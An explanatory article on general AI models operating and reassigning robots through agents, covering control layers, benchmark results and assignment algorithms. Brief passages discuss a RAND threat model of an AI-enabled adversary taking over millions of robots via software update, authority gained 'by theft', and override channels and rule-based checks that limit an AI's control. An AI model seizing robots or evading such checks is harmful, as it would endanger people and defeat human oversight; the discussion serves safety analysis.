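# Controlling physical robots through AI agents: assignment, wireless links, security and independence

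## What does it mean for a general AI to control robots through agents?

Most robots run software built for one type of machine. Since 2022, researchers have also connected robots to large language models (LLMs), the general AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models already operate web browsers and write code. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. A robot-use agent is a general model that operates a robot as a tool, through the robot's sensor and motor interfaces.

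Suppose a fire service gives an AI system one mission, to find everyone still inside a burning warehouse. The system starts three agents and gives each one a robot. The first agent uses a drone to look through the upper windows, the second searches the ground floor with a four-legged robot, and the third uses a wheeled robot with an arm to carry breathing masks in from the truck. When the drone's camera shows a person behind a jammed door, the system takes the wheeled robot off its delivery and sends it to the door, while the other two robots continue their tasks. The program that divides the mission, starts the agents and assigns the robots is called the orchestrator. Deciding which robot does which task, and changing that decision later, is called task allocation.

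The warehouse is invented, but researchers have simulated something similar. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) simulated a city of 100 regions with spreading fires and moving groups of people whom the robots had to escort to safety. One central LLM wrote subtasks for the whole team, with no separate agent for each robot. A conventional optimisation program then assigned the subtasks to ground robots to minimise total time, and it could move a half-finished subtask to another robot if the switch saved enough time.

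### Five premises

The claim behind the warehouse case is that a general AI could use robots at large in this way, starting an agent for each task and giving it whichever body suits the job. It has five premises:

1. A general model can operate a robot well enough to do useful work.
2. The AI can run many agents at once and keep their work coordinated.
3. Networked robots are interchangeable enough for a controller to switch them between agents and tasks.
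4. The link between controller and robot is good enough. This includes its latency, the delay between an event at the robot and the arrival of the command that answers it.
5. The controller obtains authority over the robots, by grant or by theft.

The conclusion depends on all five. Without the first, the agents have bodies they cannot use, and without the second, the AI is a single operator with a single machine. If robots are not interchangeable, the wheeled robot keeps delivering masks and the door stays shut. If the link is poor, commands arrive too late or, during a link loss (an interruption of communication), not at all. A controller without authority over the robots cannot command them, however capable it is.

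How well each premise holds depends on the place. In a warehouse with good wireless coverage and forty machines from one maker, all five might hold on an ordinary day, but the fourth might fail during a fire. Evidence for one premise also does little to support the others. For example, a video of an LLM stacking blocks is relevant only to the first.

The second premise is harder to meet than it looks because it requires coordinating many copies of a program, not just starting them. Mendoza and colleagues identify three ways an LLM orchestrator breaks down on a long mission: its prompt grows without limit, its reasoning gets worse as the number of robots and targets grows, and it stops monitoring the area after covering it once.

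An AI's authority over robots can be narrow. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), an architecture for a team of different kinds of robots, the LLM can propose a plan, but only a separate rule-based program, which checks every step, can set a robot in motion. An owner can also keep an override channel, a connection that lets an authorised person stop or redirect a robot. Anyone who stole the AI's authority would have to get around these limits.

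### Where the claim comes from

Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, makes the most direct case for the first premise in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026). He treats a robot as one more tool for an LLM, like a calculator or a web search, with the model as "puppeteer". Researchers used to object that LLMs could plan for a robot but not fully control it, because they responded too slowly, had poor spatial intelligence and didn't understand causes and physics well enough. Isola thinks newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, are weakening these objections.

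His main argument is that if an LLM can operate robots competently, every robot with an internet connection becomes a potential tool for it, whether it is a car or a factory arm, and an improvement to the model reaches all of them at once. Robot intelligence today mostly runs on the robot itself, and engineers adapt it to each type of machine, so it spreads slowly and by deliberate choice. An LLM instead runs in data centres that robots reach over the internet, and nobody has to tune it to a particular body.

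Isola concedes that dedicated systems still perform far better than LLM-controlled robots, and he only suspects that the problems of latency and reliability can be overcome. But he expects LLM control to spread faster. He says at one point that the robot's software needs no modification, and then a few lines later that it needs an update to give the agent access to its sensors and actuators (the parts that move it). The second claim seems right, and it matters for the fifth premise because someone has to issue that update. Isola notes that users would presumably give permission and that the connection could be vulnerable to hacks. He does not discuss how one AI would coordinate many robots.

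In a blog post for the research group RethinkX, Adam Dorr describes AI agents that "teleport" in and out of robot bodies. He argues that this is possible because a robot's mind and body are not inherently coupled. In his first example, set in 2035, a parent goes shopping with two small children, and the family's AI assistant takes over the grocery store's humanoid robot because it already knows what help the parent likes. In his second, expert AIs enter any humanoid on demand, so one robot can mind children in the morning, fight fires in the afternoon and perform neurosurgery in the evening. Dorr thinks it makes little practical difference whether the skill comes from one superintelligent AI or a collection of specialists, and he imagines a single mind with a body of hundreds or thousands of robots.

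Dorr offers no test of this forecast. Software can in principle move from one machine to another, but that does not make a robot hand built to handle boxes fit for surgery. Software that produces movement also needs some preparation before it can control a new body. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, a model made to run on robots, adapts to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples, which is a small amount of work.

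In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary, with consequences from stalking to attacks on ports. Their warning depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can, and they stress that experts disagree on when it might arrive. Their worst case also requires robots that move well, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run the AGI on board. They think a robot without that hardware would probably be less useful to such an adversary.

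RAND and Isola both describe a software update, but they differ on where the controller runs. Isola's robots need no powerful computer because the model stays in the data centre, so a defender can separate a robot from its controller by cutting the connection. In RAND's worst case, the controller is on the robot itself. The attacker needs a link to install it, but cutting the link afterwards may have little effect.

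### From mission to motor

The parts of a robot's control system run at very different speeds, which affects how much of it can run in a data centre. Humanoid, a robot maker, describes the layers of its own software in *KinetIQ*, from control of a whole fleet down to control of a single joint. Figure, another robot maker, does the same for a single robot in *Introducing Helix 02*.

| Layer | What it settles | KinetIQ | Helix 02 |
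|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Which robot does which job | Seconds to minutes and beyond | No such layer described |
| Single robot | The order of steps in a job | Seconds to minutes | "Slow" reasoning, no rate given |
| Policy | The next movement | 10 times a second | 200 times a second |
| Whole body | Joint commands and balance | 50 times a second | 1,000 times a second |
| Joints | Response to impacts and disturbances | 1,000 times a second | Included in the layer above |

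One of Humanoid's example jobs is picking a bottle of oil from a shelf. The fleet layer gives the job to a robot. The next layer, where the company can use general frontier models, breaks it into steps such as driving to the shelf, finding the bottle, grasping it and checking the result. It passes each movement step down as a short written instruction.

That instruction goes to a policy, a trained program that turns what a robot senses into movements. KinetIQ's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The term VLA dates from July 2023, when Google announced its RT-2 model, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. KinetIQ's policy plans one to two seconds of movement at a time, as target positions for parts such as the hands and pelvis. Below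 it, a fast on-board loop called low-level control sets joint positions or forces and keeps the robot upright.

Lower layers also report problems to the layers above them. The policy continually estimates how many steps remain in the task, and if that number stops falling, the layer above can retry, try something else or refer the problem to the fleet layer. The fleet layer can then give the task to a different robot without restarting the whole operation. This commercial design reassigns tasks as in the warehouse case, though Humanoid gives no figures for how often reassignment succeeds.

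The layers also show how far Dorr's separation of mind and body goes, since the higher layers are more interchangeable between robots than those closer to the motors. Humanoid can run the same planning logic on different robots if they offer compatible tools, and it uses one arm and torso controller for both its wheeled and its two-legged machines. Only the two-legged robot uses the walking policy.

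Speed and size determine where each layer can run. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* puts the largest VLAs in wide use at about 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a trained model, and cites estimates in the trillions for a model like GPT-6 Astra. A model that large does not fit on a robot, so it has to run in a data centre, and both thinking time and the network delay each decision. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) estimates that directly controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second. LLMs managed one every two and a half to five seconds, even without extended reasoning. That delay hardly matters for deciding which robot should go to the door, but it is far too long for keeping a robot upright.

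The policy layer can run on the robot or in the cloud, and Humanoid runs its VLA in both places. The cloud lets its engineers try larger models, but network delays can cause visible pauses between stretches of movement. To avoid these pauses, the model computes the next stretch while the robot is still carrying out the current one. It takes as input the movements the robot will complete in the meantime, so that the new stretch continues smoothly from them. Google DeepMind (2026) offers a system in which a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 acts as the agent and makes the plan, and a separate VLA can run on the robot.

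A model in the cloud doesn't have to be general, either. In October 2026 two startups, Physical Intelligence and Generalist, opened waiting lists for remote access to their specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* explains that such models take in camera images and other sensor data and return a list of actions for the robot. Conversely, Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, used a vision-language model that was trained on internet data and ran on the robot itself at seven to nine cycles a second.

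### Four arrangements that look alike

People use "AI-controlled robot" for several different things. Teleoperation is direct control of a robot from a distance. In its familiar form, a person uses a joystick or virtual-reality headset and decides every movement, though the robot may keep its own balance.

In AI teleoperation, an AI takes the person's place. Understanding Robots describes GPT-6 Astra controlling robot arms this way. It specifies the exact positions the gripper should move to, stopping for seconds at a time to work out the next one. Isola's word "puppeteer" fits this arrangement best.

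In the third arrangement, an AI supervises policies that already run on the robot. Berman and colleagues had Claude steer a four-legged robot by sending speeds and turns to an existing walking policy, which converted them into steps. Models that mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves could complete real navigation tasks this way. Reports of such work easily blur the difference between supervising a policy and driving the joints. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which LLMs control a simulated humanoid. Each model writes code to direct the robot while a separate controller keeps it balanced, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, but the word "drive" in the first title suggests more direct control.

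Finally, a robot can act alone, with its own software making every decision after someone starts it. Figure says its humanoid did this when it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes and 61 actions, using only on-board sensors and no human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company did not disclose error rates or how many attempts the film took. The use of on-board sensors also does not establish where the computing happened. The military counterpart is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated.

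Viewers often cannot tell these arrangements apart. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small survey of ten videos from robot makers, found no statement in five of them about whether the robot was acting by itself, and claims of autonomy in three, all from Figure. A single robot can also switch from one arrangement to another within a minute. Humanoid's operators can interrupt a working robot with a spoken or typed correction, and a person then takes over as supervisor from an AI.

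When the connection drops, a teleoperated arm stops, whether a person or an AI was operating it. A supervised robot can finish its current instruction but must then wait, and a robot acting alone continues. The warehouse mission could use either AI teleoperation or AI supervision. AI teleoperation depends heavily on the general model and the link. Supervision depends less on both, provided that every robot in the pool already has a competent policy that an unfamiliar agent can call. Robots working alone don't need a link during the job, but without one the orchestrator can't send any of them to the jammed door.

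## How well can general AI models operate a robot today?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can place a block with a real robot arm almost every time, but takes about two and a half minutes. On a set of real desk tasks that need two arms, it succeeds 7% of the time. Results for general models vary this much because they depend on the robot, the task and the kind of command the model can send.

### From planning to direct control

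Early systems used the language model as a planner. In SayCan (2022), the model chose among skills that the robot had already learned, and those skills produced all the movement. In Code as Policies, from the same year, the model wrote a program that could call functions for seeing and moving. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that once such a program was running, its code determined the next step without the model. Both systems relied on movement software that people had prepared, so they tested whether a model could choose sensible steps, which is easier than carrying them out.

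In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) call the newer approach direct robot control. In this form of AI teleoperation, the model itself outputs the numbers, such as a position and angle for the gripper, and sees new camera images after each command.

Researchers use the word "direct" for tasks of very different difficulty. When a model gives a target for the gripper, conventional software on the robot works out how each joint should move. Setting the force of every motor in a legged robot is harder because the model has to do it without such software.

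### Anthropic's tests on several robot bodies

*Claude plays robotics* (July 2026) covers a much wider range of machines than most later tests. Berman and colleagues gave twelve models simple simulated control problems, such as keeping a pendulum upright and playing a pinball-like game that the team invented so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The models also controlled a simulated four-legged robot (the Unitree Go2, with 12 powered joints), a simulated humanoid (the Unitree G1, with 29) and a simulated arm in a kitchen. The team also did a smaller number of informal runs on a real Go2.

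The models had four ways to control these bodies, though not every body came with all four:

- **Direct control:** the model chose each low-level action, such as the force at a joint or a small movement of the gripper.
- **Code:** the model wrote a Python program that turned sensor readings into actions.
- **Training:** the model designed a training run in which a new policy learned by trial and error, and that policy then controlled the robot.
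- **Supervision:** the model gave higher-level commands to an existing policy.

For the simple problems and the legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator whenever a model chose an action or wrote code. Without the pause, the models' slow responses alone would have made almost every direct test fail. The scores for these tests therefore estimate what a model could do if it answered instantly. The arm has a fixed base and can wait without falling, so its simulation kept running.

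The composite score, which averages normalised results over almost every body and task, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. It is useful for ranking models, but it is not a success rate, and the results for each body are more informative.

Legged robots were the hardest. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could keep the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the team counted as stable balance. But the team reset the robot between attempts, and only a few models balanced it robustly on the first try. When the starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. No model got the humanoid up from the floor. When models were given four hours and a graphics processor to train control policies, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best ones for legged robots. The stronger models did reasonably well at getting the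 four-legged robot to stand this way, but none got the humanoid to stand.

With the arm, the models attempted 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. They commanded small gripper movements and received images and force readings after each one. Each model made 200 attempts under direct control, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes. Newer models got further before failing, and Opus 4.6 reached and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4.

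A small tool changed these results more than a new model did. Berman and colleagues added a cursor, a red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X to any point and get the name of the object there and its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects, which contain similar information, made little difference. The model could probably interpret the task but not judge from the image exactly where its gripper was, and the cursor helped by giving it a numerical distance. Extra reasoning time did little for most models.

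Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the model itself. Success rose fivefold with the cursor while the model stayed the same, which supports this conclusion well. A poor score under direct control is therefore weak evidence about what a model could do in practice, since anyone who connects it to a robot can give it better tools.

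#### Finding the way

The searching robot in the warehouse case would have to find its way around a building. Berman and colleagues tested this ability by having the models steer the simulated Go2 through an existing walking policy on eleven tasks, including mazes, searches and returning to the start from memory. Mythos Preview scored about 54 out of 100 at its best setting and Opus 4.6 about 40. Adding a compass reading improved results in every configuration the team tried, which again suggests that the models lacked basic information about where they were.

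The models had the most trouble when they had to plan a long route in advance. Mythos Preview learned to plan a walk through an L-shaped hallway after one practice run. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 reached the end after twenty practice runs.

The same weakness appeared on the real Go2. Berman and colleagues asked models to walk it once around the office corridors using vision alone, and every model failed, whatever help the team provided. Models passed openings without turning, or acted as if they had entered a corridor when they had not. In another run, Opus 4.6 classified a small trash can as safely to the left, then walked the robot into it and dragged the can for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards a glass door because the door reflected the target table, and someone had to stop the robot. The runs were too few and informal to give a failure rate,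 but a fire crew could not rely on a search robot that makes such mistakes in an ordinary office.

#### When supervision makes things worse

Because direct control is difficult, an obvious alternative is to have a trained policy make the movements while the LLM supervises it. Berman and colleagues tried this in the kitchen with a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement of the arm. The LLM could accept the proposal, change it or substitute its own.

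Every LLM did far better supervising MolmoAct than controlling the robot directly. But on the 40 familiar tasks, every LLM with MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, despite its higher composite score, did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. Berman and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much the LLMs lowered performance. They write in their summary that the best supervisors close most of the gap, but in their detailed results they describe every model as "substantially worse" than MolmoAct alone.

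The team then wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed in baseline trials. Several LLMs did improve on the policy in these tasks, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them. The sample was small, at 36 attempts per model, and any success counts as an improvement over a policy that never succeeds. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an LLM can help only when the policy is struggling, and it has to detect when that is. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did not detect this, and followed MolmoAct about as often when it was failing as when it was competent.

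Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which also plans for a separate VLA, would need the same judgement about when to interfere.

All of these results warrant some caution. Anthropic ran the tests, and six of the twelve models were its own, though it used the same fixed set of prompts for every model, which reduces the risk of favouring Claude. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra.

### Project Fetch: connecting to an unfamiliar robot

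An agent given control of a new robot must first find the robot's cameras, read its sensors and learn how to send it commands. This is harder than it sounds, and two Anthropic experiments measured the difficulty.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly split eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other relied on the internet and its own knowledge. Each team had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with the team's own program, and finally without human steering.

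The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting to the robot, where the other team believed incorrect information online, rejected the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But the other team was faster at some tasks, including writing the program that steered the robot. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball autonomously.

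At that time Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, since it got stuck on the connection. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tried again with Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch: Phase two*. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished in 2025, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
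|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still could not retrieve the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball, in position to knock it towards the start, but then controlled the ball too poorly. People with a handheld controller had retrieved it after some practice, because they noticed when the ball drifted and adjusted their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that retrieved the ball without a person at the controls.

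The comparison rests on one team in each human group and three runs of the model, and the company tested its own product with its own staff as participants. The robot could already walk, so the experiment didn't require low-level control. Opus 4.7 wrote software quickly, producing about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, and much of it worked the first time. This is good evidence that a general model can take over an unfamiliar robot of a common type without weeks of engineering. It is weak evidence of how well the model would then handle objects, and the result with the ball suggests that it would handle them badly.

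### GPT-6 Astra on robot arms

Most newer tests use robot arms, though some use other kinds of robots. In a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called Drone-Bench, for example, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs test whether models can fly a drone to find and follow a target. But most of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from robots that stand still and handle objects.

Du and colleagues collected results for Astra on twelve benchmarks, partly from their own runs and partly from records that others had released. The model had no training or demonstrations for the particular tasks. Six of the twelve show the spread:

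| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX | Tests of whether a policy copes with changed scenes | 64 | 98% |
| OpenViTac | Close-fitting assembly and insertion, using cameras only | 130 | 80% |
| Astranomy | Simulated picking and placing | 56 | 52% |
| ContactBench 1.0 | Everyday handling with a lot of contact | 71 | 48% |
| RoboDojo | A broad range of simulated tasks | 2,100 | 22% |
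| StationeryBench | Real desk tasks with two arms | 100 | 7% |

The 98% is not directly comparable with the 5.5% that Mythos Preview achieved on kitchen tasks adapted from the original LIBERO, because the tasks, commands and software around the model all differ. But the gap is so large that some of it probably reflects progress between models.

A 22% success rate on *RoboDojo* is a better guide to general ability than a near-perfect score on a narrower set of tasks. *RoboDojo* has 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots, designed to be harder and more varied than the usual short exercises. It also accounts for most of the attempts that Du and colleagues analysed.

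StationeryBench comes from Robocurve, a startup that tests AI models on real robots. The company warns on its Y Combinator page that models which look strong in simulation can do much worse on real hardware, though it has a commercial interest in that view. In a separate Robocurve test, described by Ge and colleagues, Astra placed a block correctly in 19 of 20 trials on real arms, with a limit of 20 commands and at a quarter of the normal speed. Real hardware therefore cannot fully explain the 7%, and the desk tasks must be harder in other ways.

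#### How Astra fails

Du and colleagues examined individual actions because an engineer cannot learn what to fix from a success rate. They required Astra to state its intention with every command, for example to grasp a particular object. A second copy of Astra, acting as a critic, then checked the camera images from before and after the action against that intention and classified any failure.

Only 0.2% of Astra's failures were actions that contradicted the object, order or category in its stated intention. The critic judged each action against that intention and not against the task, so a model that intended to press the wrong button and pressed it would pass.

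Most failures were physical, and the most common was a bad grasp. Three out of five bad grasps failed while the gripper was closing, typically because it pinched only an edge of the object or closed beside or above it. The gripper was often only slightly off in depth or sideways position. The cursor tool partly corrected the same weakness in the Anthropic tests, which used a different company's model, so current general models probably share it.

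Astra eventually recovered from 58% of all failures, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. When it missed a grasp, it could try again and usually succeeded. It was much worse at precise fitting, where it recovered from only about a third of failures and extra attempts did not help. In nearly one in ten grasp failures, Astra did not notice that the gripper was empty and went on with the lifting or carrying motion.

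Recovery also explains why Astra completed 98% of LIBERO-MAX tasks but only 22% of RoboDojo tasks, even though only half of its actions fully achieved their stated aim on LIBERO-MAX, compared with 77% on RoboDojo. On LIBERO-MAX, which is easier, the model could keep trying until something worked. A typical RoboDojo attempt took about 50 actions, and a single failure that the model could not undo was enough to make the attempt fail.

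Because Astra judged its own work, Du and colleagues had people label 400 of the actions. Astra agreed with them on 79% of outcomes. The paper also gives a figure above 90%, but that includes cases where the annotators first disagreed with Astra and then accepted its answer on review, so 79% is the safer figure. This uncertainty affects the analysis of individual failures but not the task success rates, which do not depend on Astra's judgments.

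### What better tools add

Asking a model to choose every movement is slow, and choosing movements is the part of the job it does worst. Ge and colleagues tried a compromise between direct control and the older method of writing a whole program. One AI agent writes and tests a set of tools, such as "pick and place". A second agent looks at the scene and calls a tool, which then carries out the approach, grasp, transfer, release and retreat without consulting the model. When the tool finishes, the agent looks again and decides what to do next.

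They compared this with direct control on five RoboDojo tasks: pouring liquid, pouring balls, folding clothes, swapping blocks and stacking blocks. Each of four models made 25 attempts with each method. Average success rose from 18% to 53%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rising from 32% to 60%, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 16% to 52%.

The block-swapping task inflates the average gain from tools. No model ever swapped the blocks under direct control, while three of the four always did with tools. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the tool for this task contained part of the procedure for solving it. Without this task, tools still raise the average from 22.5% to 42.5%.

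Astra and Opus 5.5 succeeded 56% of the time when they could decide what to do after each tool call, but only 24% of the time when they had to write one complete program in advance using the same tools. Writing the program in advance is close to the original Code as Policies design, and its weakness is that the model isn't monitoring the robot when something goes wrong, such as a block slipping.

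A person using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, or 92%, compared with 60% for the best model. The tools are therefore not what limits the models now. The gap must come from perception and judgement: choosing the right point in the image, picking the right tool, and noticing that something has gone wrong.

Other work also suggests that the interface matters. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models that wrote code to control robots and found that success fell as the researchers removed human-designed functions. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) adds, from the same CaP-X results, that higher-level functions help small models most. This fits the figures from Ge and colleagues, where the tools added 40 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored lowest under direct control, and 28 for Opus 5.5, which scored highest.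 An owner who supplies good tools may therefore not need the most capable model. An owner who wants to limit what an AI can do with a robot has to consider the tools as well as the model.

### Comparison with dedicated robot models

Whether dedicated systems still outperform LLMs, as Isola thinks, depends on how much preparation they get.

When neither has been trained for the task, the general model now tends to outperform the robot model. Du and colleagues tested Astra under this condition against π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and InternW0-Δ, another recent robot model, and Astra did much better than either. Results from Nvidia's simulated test of 120 picking and placing tasks also favour Astra. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 28.0% for π0.5 and 7.2% for Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6. Astra scored 52% on the same test in the Astranomy study, but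 from only 56 attempts, too few to cover all 120 tasks.

These comparisons favour the general model, because users normally train a VLA further for their specific job. On the public RoboDojo leaderboard, the best dedicated policy averages 58.1% on the five tasks that Ge and colleagues used, and Astra averages 34.4% with the benchmark's standard tools. With Ge and colleagues' tools, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts (60%), but this was under a different protocol, and one more failure would have put it behind the best dedicated policy. Ge and colleagues also chose the five tasks and had an agent write a special tool for one of them. These results suggest that a general model with well-made tools can roughly match the best dedicated policy on some tasks.

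The general model has a clearer advantage when the surroundings change. Ge and colleagues report that when RoboDojo randomises the layout of a scene, dedicated policies keep a median of only 12 to 16% of their earlier success, while Astra keeps 87%. A dedicated policy that had worked half the time would work about 7% of the time. This matters a great deal for an AI meant to use whatever robot is nearby, because it will seldom know the room in advance.

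Dedicated robot models are still much faster than general ones. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model packs 165 products an hour in a warehouse with little human help, or about one every 22 seconds. Figure says its humanoid averaged about four seconds per action at the dishwasher. Astra needed two and a half minutes to place a block, partly because of Robocurve's speed limit. Even with the tools from Ge and colleagues, Opus 5.5 averaged more than 13 minutes per attempt at one of the five RoboDojo tasks.

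The commercial figures need more caution than the benchmark results. RoboHorizon reports the company's own measurements, and the 92% in its title is the share of time that another system ran without human intervention, not the share of tasks it completed correctly. Even so, the difference in pace is too large for measurement problems to explain. A warehouse that packs the same goods all day has little reason to put a general model in charge of each movement. A robot that has to open an unfamiliar door once could use one, unless a delay of several minutes is unacceptable, as it would be in a fire.

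## How would an AI assign and reassign many robots?

Assigning a robot to a job requires much less speed than controlling its arm, so a general model's slow reactions matter less when it manages a fleet. The harder part is keeping track of many robots and tasks as both change. Conventional programs assign robots well once they have a list of tasks and an estimate of the time, energy or other resources each robot would need for each task. LLMs can write the task list from a spoken or written request in ordinary language. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, however, they also sent two robots to the same job and assigned jobs to robots that could not reach them.

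### The assignment cycle

In the warehouse case, the orchestrator would repeat these steps for as long as the mission lasted:

1. List every robot with its abilities, position, battery charge and current task.
2. Divide the mission into tasks, and note which tasks must wait for others.
3. Estimate what each task would cost each robot, and assign the robots.
4. Start an agent for each task and give it control of its robot.
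5. Monitor progress through the agents' reports and the robots' sensors.
6. Detect when a task has failed, stalled or become pointless.
7. Take the robot away from its agent and bring it to a safe state.
8. Pass on what the agent knew to whichever agent continues the task or takes over the robot.

To compare robots, the orchestrator needs a description of what each one can do. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes EMOS, a system that builds a "Robot Resume" for each machine from a technical description of its body. The robot's agent uses the resume to judge whether the robot can do each subtask it receives. *Physical Agentic AI* instead gives each robot a library of skills, which lists each skill's inputs, the conditions that must hold before it starts, its intended effects and the resources it uses. The library is a better guide to what a robot can do with its present software,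 while the resume better shows what its body could do.

Tasks often depend on each other. In one test in *Physical Agentic AI*, a four-legged robot must wait for a humanoid to load it before leaving. In another, a ground vehicle has to drive to a place that a drone has not found yet, so the plan leaves the destination blank, and the program that runs the plan fills it in when the drone reports.

The orchestrator also needs a rule for when to reconsider its assignments. *FLEET* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for teams of different robots that does so when a task finishes or runs late, when sensor readings contradict each other, or when a robot meets a new obstacle. Mendoza and colleagues compared such triggers with replanning at fixed intervals in their simulated city with spreading fires. Fixed intervals used fewer LLM calls, but people took about a third longer to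 reach safety, averaging 137 simulation steps instead of 102. Each step represented 100 seconds, so the difference was almost an hour.

### Handing over a robot or a task

Sometimes a task needs a new agent, or a new robot. Suppose the agent that controls the wheeled robot in the warehouse crashes. The new agent needs the map, the robot's position on it, the state of the task and a record of what the gripper is holding. If the robot breaks down, the map and the task history are still useful, but the replacement has to fetch the breathing masks from the broken robot's gripper or start again from the truck.

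A handover therefore needs more than a report that an action "succeeded". *Towards Agentic Robots* makes this point and adds that a robot taking over part of a shared task also needs information about its teammates' progress and the resources available to it. The system in *Physical Agentic AI* returns the robot's state with the result of every skill.

Even a full record can be wrong. In nearly one in ten of its failed grasps, GPT-6 Astra didn't notice that the gripper was empty, so it would have told the agent replacing it that the robot was holding something. A new agent should check the gripper with a camera or force sensor before moving the robot.

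A robot may still be carrying out the old agent's instruction when a new agent takes over, because a policy like Humanoid's plans one to two seconds of movement ahead. The new agent has to cancel that movement or wait for it to end. It can't always cancel immediately, because an arm that has pushed a box halfway onto a shelf must finish the push or pull the box back.

Two agents must never command one robot at the same time. If one agent orders the wheeled robot back to the truck while another orders it to push the jammed door, each command is reasonable, but the robot may do neither job or hit someone while turning. Ordinary software can often repeat or undo a conflicting action, but a robot can't undo a collision. Neither agent can learn from the result either, because the robot's movements no longer follow from that agent's commands alone.

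Engineers of distributed software usually prevent such conflicts with a lease. The orchestrator gives one agent control for a limited time and assigns each new lease a higher number than the last. The robot rejects any command with an older number, so a late message from the previous agent has no effect. If the connection drops, the lease expires on its own.

*Physical Agentic AI* goes further by preventing agents from commanding robots directly. Before each step, its rule-based program checks that the robot has the skill, that the inputs are valid and match what the user asked for, and that the step is next in the plan. It also checks the robot's current state and any information another robot was supposed to supply. The researchers tested this on a simulated drone and ground vehicle and on a real humanoid with a four-legged robot. Better information about the robots' skills improved the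 LLM's plans, but more than 20% of the steps it tried to start were still invalid. The checking program blocked every invalid step, including the faults the researchers had inserted on purpose.

That is strong evidence for putting the checks outside the LLM, but weaker evidence of safety in general, because the program can only enforce rules that someone wrote. When an approved step fails on the robot, the system halts the mission and reports the failure instead of finding another robot.

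### The assignment problem

The third step of the cycle can be stated exactly as an assignment problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of giving task j to robot i, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if robot i gets task j and 0 otherwise. The problem is to minimise the total cost, Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, while giving each task one robot and no robot more than one task.

Suppose three robots would need the following numbers of minutes for three tasks:

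| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Robot B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Robot C | 9 | 10 | 4 |

The obvious method, choosing the pair of robot and task with the shortest time first, doesn't always minimize the total time. In this example, it assigns robot A to task 1 for 2 minutes and robot C to task 3 for 4 minutes, which leaves robot B with task 2 for 8 minutes, a total of 14. In the best assignment, A does task 2, B does task 1 and C does task 3, for a total of 10 minutes. A takes one minute longer than before, but B takes five minutes less.

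Three robots and three tasks can be matched in only six ways, so a program can try them all. Twenty robots and twenty tasks can be matched in more than two quintillion ways. In 1955 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn published a way to find the best assignment without trying every one. He named it the Hungarian method because it built on the work of two Hungarians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry.

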